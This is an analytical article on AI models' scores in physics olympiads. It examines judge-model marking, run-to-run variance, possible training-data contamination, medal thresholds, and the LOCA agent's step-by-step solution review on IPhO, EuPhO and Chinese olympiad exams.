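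The same fourteen models took both exams, so the rise in scores does not reflect progress in AI. The 2026 exam may have been easier for them. The judge also changed, and eight of the models received images of the original pages in 2026, whereas all fourteen worked from text in 2025. The exam is no longer informative for the top six models, because a single marking decision could separate them or leave them tied.

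Huawei reports 28.6 out of 30 for its assistant Celia, and Meta claimed a perfect theory score in August. Both are similar to the other reported results, but they can't be used to rank the systems, because Celia is only 1.4 marks below a perfect score. Six judge models differed by more than that, by up to 2 marks on average, when they marked the same set of answers to this exam.

Huawei's claim includes a quoted statement from the IPhO secretariat, but a quotation passed on by the company does not establish that the olympiad itself awarded the marks. The secretariat would have to confirm who marked the solutions, which version of the scheme they used, and whether anyone moderated the marks. Meta's perfect score would need the same confirmation.

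None of the scores in this section is known to come from the IPhO's own markers. The human markers in the research papers were the teams' own experts, recruited medallists or, in Huang's case, the author. Google used experts independent of the company, but doesn't connect them with the IPhO in its document. An olympiad's own markers can grade a model's solutions, as the International Mathematical Olympiad's coordinators did for Google in 2025.

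### Three markings of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro has three published scores on IPhO 2025. The evaluations differed in much besides their markers, so the markers alone may not explain the differences between the scores.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21.4 out of 30 | 22.7 out of 29.4 | 24.1 out of 30 |
| Attempts | Average of five | Average of eight | Apparently one |
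| Marker | Group of experts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two medallists, jointly |
| Credit | Scoring points addressed | Larger of answer and step marks | Official scheme, with partial credit |
| Drawing tasks | In the total | Left out | In the total, with credit for some clear descriptions |
| Preparation | Team's own version of the exam | Separate questions with added context and units | Digitised exam, checked by medallists |

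The missing drawing tasks lower the score in Yu and colleagues' test. Scaled to 30, it would be 23.2. However, the combining rule and the added context may have raised the score.

Chance could account for part of the difference between the reported scores. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the model's total had a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs, so an average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.5. If runs varied by a similar amount in the other tests, an average of eight has a standard error of about 0.4. The gaps between 21.4 and 22.7, and between 21.4 and the single run at 24.1, are then each about twice what chance would typically produce. Chance could easily produce the gap between 22.7 and 24.1.

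The score from HIPHO's machine judge lies between the two from human markers, so these scores are not evidence that the judge was more generous than people. They don't rule it out either, because a generous judge could have offset a harder version of the exam. The medallists gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest of the three scores, although they were strict enough to give GPT-5 two zeros in the clock problem. Perhaps Gemini wrote an unusually good set of solutions that time.

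Zhao and colleagues still have the answers that their medallists marked, so it would take little work to run HIPHO's judge on them and compare its marks directly with the medallists'.

### Contamination

If a model's training data included the exam, the model may have memorized the answers. Marking the steps does little to guard against this, because the official solutions are also public, and a model that has memorized them can reproduce the steps too.

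Gemini 3.1 Pro's published knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends, is January 2025, six months before the IPhO 2025 exam. Huang, whose perfect score depends on this model, nevertheless warns that it could have been trained on the problems. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text, and in post-training, developers improve it with a smaller set of high-quality material, including reasoning problems. Pre-training is so expensive that several successive models often share it. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the published cutoff usually describes only the pre-training data. Developers would want recent olympiad problems with verified answers for post-training. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, so its developers could have added problems from July 2025 at that stage without contradicting the cutoff.

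The release date is a safer guide than the cutoff. A model whose weights were final before the exam cannot have trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable version came out on 17 June 2025, and the exam took place on 21 July. Zhao and colleagues call it the only narrow case of this kind in their study. (One of their table captions says that all five of the models their medallists marked came out before the competition, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025.)

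Even a release date before the exam doesn't prove that a model running on a company's servers wasn't trained on the problems, because the company can update the model without changing its name. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat their IPhO 2026 results as free of contamination, although every model they tested had an announced release date of May 2026 or earlier. Models with open weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a dated copy.

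Huang wrote in March 2026 that Qiu and colleagues' study was the only evaluation on IPhO 2025 with human marking and no contamination. The 24.1 that medallists gave Gemini 2.5 Pro now seems to come from a second such evaluation. Both evaluations reported scores well below those of later models, whose evaluations apparently did not meet both conditions.

P1's own training problems stop at 2023, but the team had no control over the data Alibaba used to train the starting model. Alibaba released that family of models in 2025, so the 2024 exam may already have been in the training data.

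If contamination had a large effect, models should do unusually well on older exams. In *HIPHO*'s tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.2 marks more on IPhO 2024 than on IPhO 2025, and P1 scored 3.5 more. But the average gold medallist also scored 1.9 more in 2024, so that exam was probably easier. GPT-5 scored 2.1 marks less on the older exam, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2 on both. These differences are too inconsistent to show contamination. In the 2026 results, by contrast, all fourteen models did better on the newest exam, the one they were least likely to have seen. Because the exams and procedures differ, this doesn't rule out contamination in the 2025 scores, but it does suggest that models can score 29 or more without having memorised the paper.

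Mistakes in the official solutions offer a more direct test of whether a model has seen them. IPhO's solution to sub-question B.3 of the champagne problem gives a formula for the film thickness that has the wrong units. A solver is unlikely to arrive at that formula independently, so a model that writes it has probably seen the solution. A correct formula is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a capable model could remember the problem and still do the algebra correctly. Errors that aren't in the official solution are mild evidence against recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the force in the clock problem the wrong sign in a quarter of its first attempts, which is unlikely if it was reproducing the official answer. Huang has published only the agent's final solutions, but anyone with access to the model could generate more first attempts and look for both kinds of error.

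## The same marking on other physics olympiads

The IPhO is one of seven competitions in *HIPHO*. Yu and colleagues collected thirteen exams from 2024 and 2025, gave them to the same 30 models and awarded medals for each exam. Only seven of the exams have official marking schemes, and on the other six a model's score depends on its final answers.

### Medals without marking schemes

The exams with marking schemes are the 2024 and 2025 IPhO, European and Nordic-Baltic olympiads, and the 2025 Asian olympiad. The six without schemes are the 2024 and 2025 exams of PanPhO, PanMechanics and F=MA. PanPhO is an invitational contest for schools in and around China's Pearl River Delta, and PanMechanics is its mechanics test. F=MA is a multiple-choice mechanics exam that students take to qualify for the US national olympiad.

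The 30 models won 121 golds in total, and 75 of them were on exams without marking schemes.

| Model | Seven exams with schemes | PanPhO and PanMechanics (four exams) | F=MA (two exams) | All golds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Intern-S1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
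| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 30 models | 46 | 40 | 35 | 121 |

Leaving out the six exams without schemes would hardly change the order at the top, but further down it would leave six of the nineteen models that won gold without any. One of those six is Intern-S1, which Yu and colleagues highlight as the only open model with image input to win gold.

If anything, the lack of a marking scheme makes gold harder for the models to win. In the IPhO 2024 comparison above, counting only final answers lowered each solution's score by about 6 marks. The PanPhO and PanMechanics golds may therefore understate what the models could do, but they don't show that the working was sound.

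On F=MA, students are also marked on answers alone, so the marking is faithful to the real exam. But F=MA has no medals, so Yu and colleagues use the score that qualifies a student for the national olympiad as the gold threshold and infer the silver and bronze thresholds from the conventions of another American contest. More than a quarter of the golds in the table were given for reaching an F=MA qualifying score. GPT-4o won its only gold with an average of 15.0 out of 25, exactly the qualifying score.

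For PanPhO and PanMechanics, only the results of Hong Kong students are public. Yu and colleagues note that if all students' results were included, the top human score would probably be higher and the medal thresholds might be lower. In PanMechanics 2024, the gold threshold of 51 is also the top Hong Kong score, so it may be based on one student's score. The only three exams in *HIPHO* on which a model beat the best listed human are PanPhO 2024 and the two PanMechanics tests.

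The Nordic-Baltic thresholds are unfair to the models instead. That olympiad combines theory and experiment in one 72-mark paper, and medals depend on the total. In 2025, a student needed 28.6 marks for gold, or 40% of the paper. The models could attempt only questions worth 43.5 marks, so they needed 66% of those marks for gold.

### Ten golds on the Asian exam, none on the European

Three of the 2025 theory exams are worth 30 marks and have official marking schemes. Ten of the 30 models won gold on the Asian exam, three on the IPhO and none on the European exam.

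The European Physics Olympiad (EuPhO), founded in 2017, emphasises creative problem solving. An IPhO problem leads contestants through a dozen or so sub-questions. A EuPhO problem is usually much shorter and leaves them to find most of the route themselves. They may find several routes, and no single list of scoring points fits them all, so the organisers sometimes publish alternative schemes. Yu and colleagues' judge model marks the solution against each scheme and keeps the highest total:

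M = maxₖ Σⱼ sₖⱼ

where sₖⱼ is the mark for scoring point j under scheme k. A solver who uses energy instead of forces can then get full marks, as long as the organisers thought of that method. But the rule never combines lines from different schemes. A solver who starts with forces and finishes with energy could do everything right and still match only half of each list. (If the final answer is correct, *HIPHO*'s answer check restores the marks.)

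Taking the highest total also favours the solver when the judge makes random errors. Suppose two schemes should give the same mark, and the judge's totals have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark. The higher total will then be about 0.6 marks too high on average.

In *HIPHO*, the 2024 European exam has alternative marking schemes but the 2025 one does not. Ten models won gold in 2024. None did in 2025, when the best score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.9, against a gold threshold of 16.5. But the 2024 golds were narrow, with all ten scores between 20.5 and 21.9 and a threshold of 20.4, so a judge that gave each model 1.6 fewer marks would have awarded no golds in either year.

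Gemini 2.5 Pro's score still fell by 6.9 marks between the two exams, while the gold threshold fell by only 3.9.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weak 2025 results to optics problems whose figures define variables. Their averages over all thirteen exams make this plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% on optics and 79% to 89% on the other four fields, while GPT-5 scored 52% on optics and 72% to 82% on the others. Confirming that optics was responsible on this exam would require the marks for each EuPhO problem, and ideally a second attempt with the figures described in words.

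Zhao and colleagues gave models the 2025 European exam with its figures described in words, though the models were newer and the judge was different. The fourteen models averaged 15.5 marks, compared with 24.8 on the Asian exam.

| Model | Asian olympiad 2025 | European olympiad 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.75 | 23.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.50 | 22.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.44 | 20.40 |
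| GPT-5.5 | 21.50 | 19.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 28.10 | 15.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.01 | 13.30 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 22.56 | 8.20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.40 | 8.20 |

GLM-5.1 ranks second of fourteen models on the Asian exam and joint last on the European one. All the models received the same text, so not seeing the figures can't explain why GLM-5.1 scored 15 marks less than Gemini 3 Flash. A poor description of the figures could have lowered every model's score, but it would be odd for it to lower GLM-5.1's so much more.

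The European exam was also harder for students. Yu and colleagues' gold thresholds are 23.3 for the Asian exam and 16.5 for the European, a difference of 6.8 marks. The models' average fell by 9.3 marks, which is not much more, but GLM-5.1's drop of 20.2 needs further explanation.

One possibility follows from Zhao and colleagues' finding that the main errors in physics solutions in general are global, such as a wrong early approximation that spreads through the later work. An IPhO problem often lets the solver recover, because the next sub-question hints at the right approach or supplies a value. A short, open problem gives fewer such hints. It also has fewer sub-questions, so interleaved solving has less to divide up, and one unusable reply or harsh decision by the judge can lose several marks.

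Luck may matter too. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the larger V4 Pro by 7 marks on the European exam but lost to it by more than 5 on the Asian one. These explanations are guesses. Zhao and colleagues did not check their judge against medallists on this exam, and a judge that works well with forty guided sub-questions may be less reliable when a solver can choose the method. A EuPhO medallist could learn a lot by marking the answers of GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash side by side.

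Models do much better on the Asian Physics Olympiad, and Meta says its submission scored 30 out of 30 on the 2026 theory exam. This would equal the best student's score. According to the Hong Kong government's *Hong Kong team achieves excellent results at Asian Physics Olympiad* (2026), a contestant from Sha Tin College also had a perfect theory score, as did the top student in 2025. As with Meta's perfect score on the IPhO, the olympiad would have to confirm the marking.

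### From the average participant to the top student

Some of the earlier comparisons with students used national olympiads. Tschisgale and colleagues (2025) gave problems from the German Physics Olympiad to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview. On average, both did better than the human participants. Of the two, o1-preview did better on almost every problem, and how GPT-4o was prompted made little difference. The average participant in a national contest is much easier to beat than an IPhO gold medallist, so this result is compatible with GPT-4o's 10.2 marks on IPhO 2025, which earned only bronze in *HIPHO*.

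The Chinese Physics Olympiad (CPhO) is a harder comparison. Its 2025 theory exam had seven long problems worth 320 points, and the best student scored 204. *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 313 points for LOCA, an agent built at Peking University that runs Gemini 2.5 Pro in several roles.

The Chinese exam seems to be hard for students in ways that affect models less. The best student got 64% of the points, whereas the best student at IPhO 2025 got 97% of the theory marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the agent scored 88% on both exams in the same study, with 282 points on the Chinese exam and 26.4 out of 30 on the IPhO. The team classified six of the seven Chinese problems as involving complex or technical calculations, and none as requiring measurements on a figure. Long algebra under time pressure hurts a student's score far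 more than a model's, so a lead of 109 points over the best student doesn't mean the model understands that much more physics.

### How LOCA breaks up a solution

LOCA begins by rewriting the problem as a list of variables, constraints, starting conditions and goals, without trying to solve it. The model then drafts a solution, and another role expands the draft into a chain of small steps:

(P₁, D₁), (P₂, D₂), ..., (Pₘ, Dₘ)

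Pⱼ is the principle that justifies step j, such as a physical law, a mathematical identity or a condition given in the problem. Dⱼ is the derivation that applies it. For example, a step in sub-question C.1 of the IPhO galaxy problem could have Newton's second law in the vertical direction as its principle and d²z/dt² = −∂φ/∂z as its derivation. If the draft is missing a step, this role has to add it.

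Two reviewers check each step, one for the principle and one for the derivation. They assume that everything before the step is correct, so one early mistake doesn't hide the quality of the later work. An IPhO marker does much the same when carrying an error forward. The solution passes only if every step passes. Otherwise, the reviewers' comments go back to the role that writes the chain. LOCA accepts a solution after a set number of passes in a row and gives up after a set number of failures in total.

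Requiring a solution to pass several rounds of review reduces the chance of missing an error, but it also means rejecting more correct solutions. If the reviewers wrongly object to 1% of correct steps, a flawless 30-step solution passes one round only 74% of the time and three rounds in a row only 40% of the time.

The team uses a plasma problem to show why the reviewers read one step at a time. A draft solution assumed that the ions' inertia was negligible. The step-by-step reviewer calculated that the relevant frequency was about 1,000 MHz, far above the roughly 15 MHz at which ions circle in the magnetic field, and rejected the assumption. A reviewer that read the whole solution at once approved the same step as a standard approximation. Judge models may have the same weakness when they mark several pages in one call.

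LOCA was originally a tool for cleaning datasets. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *LOCA*, tested it on 100 olympiad-style problems with human-written solutions, 20 of which had wrong answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, LOCA accepted 59 solutions, only one of which was wrong, but it also rejected 22 of the 80 correct solutions. When the same model simply reviewed each solution three times, it accepted 79, of which 10 were wrong. LOCA's performance also depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-R1, 4 of the 39 accepted solutions were wrong, which is worse than some simpler methods.

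Even the figure of one in 59 may be too low. Fang and colleagues' experts used LOCA's own expanded solutions to find the wrong answers in the dataset, so they could have missed any error that those solutions hid.

### Who marked LOCA's solutions

Jian and colleagues wrote a detailed step-by-step marking scheme for the Chinese exam, "guided by" the committee that set it, and applied it to every system they tested. They thank the committee for discussing the AI solutions and for supplying the best student's score. They don't name the people or models that awarded the marks or say that the committee marked anything. So the committee's involvement supports the scheme more than the score of 313.

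| System, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro | CPhO 2025, out of 320 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 282 |
| Physics Supernova | 292 |
| Model told to think step by step | 295 |
| Model given worked examples | 302 |
| LOCA, reviewing the whole solution at once | 302 |
| LOCA, without the principle-and-derivation format in the chain | 308 |
| LOCA | 313 |

The table gives one score for each system and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. In Qiu and colleagues' IPhO test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's total had a standard deviation of 1.1 out of 30, or about 12 points out of 320. If scores vary as much here, chance could explain the differences between the versions of LOCA. The gain of 31 points over the model alone is harder to attribute to chance, especially since LOCA also improved the scores of the four other models the team tried.

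Some of that gain may come from presentation. LOCA makes the model name each principle and write out each equation, which a step-level marking scheme rewards. A solution could therefore gain marks without better physics. The team says that LOCA solved at least two sub-problems that the other methods failed to solve, so presentation isn't the whole explanation. Because the solutions are public, anyone could compare only the final answers of LOCA and the plain model to see how much of the gain remains.

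Newer models come close to LOCA's score without an agent. In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 307 on the same exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro 303.5. A judge model assigned those marks. Both models were also released after the exam, whereas the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out months before it.

LOCA also scored 28.6 out of 30 on IPhO 2025, and its underlying model predates that exam too. But Jian and colleagues replaced all the figures with written descriptions, and they don't say who marked the solutions when they describe the IPhO test.

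The score of 26.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is a reason for caution about LOCA's score, because the three other published scores for this model on this exam, given earlier, range from 21.4 to 24.1. The descriptions may have saved the model some marks for reading graphs, but probably not 5. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the model lost 3.7 marks in the last part of the clock problem, which involves no measurement from a figure, while in Jian and colleagues' test it lost 3.6 on the entire exam. Lenient marking or a lucky run could have raised LOCA's score as well.

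### The seven lost points

LOCA lost seven points on the Chinese exam, all in one problem about the Yarkovsky effect. An asteroid is hottest on its afternoon side, and the heat it radiates from there gives it a very slight push that slowly changes its orbit.

One of the two errors was a wrong sign introduced during review. The original draft had the recoil force pointing in the right direction, into the surface, but its formula was missing a factor of 2/3. After a reviewer objected that the formula had no derivation, the model added the correct factor but dropped the minus sign, which reversed the direction of the force. The reviewers accepted the new version.

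The other error was in arithmetic. The solution calculated 4σT³ for a temperature of 177.5 kelvin, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and got 1,266 watts per square metre per kelvin instead of about 1.27. It then concluded that the effect is stronger for an iron asteroid than for a stony one of the same size. With the correct value, the solution's formula makes the effect about 13 times stronger for the stony asteroid.

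Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gets this calculation right when asked to do nothing else. But when Jian and colleagues asked it to check the whole step, which already contained the wrong value of 1,266, it repeated the mistake. It recalculated the value as 1,269.1, called the difference minor and approved the conclusion.
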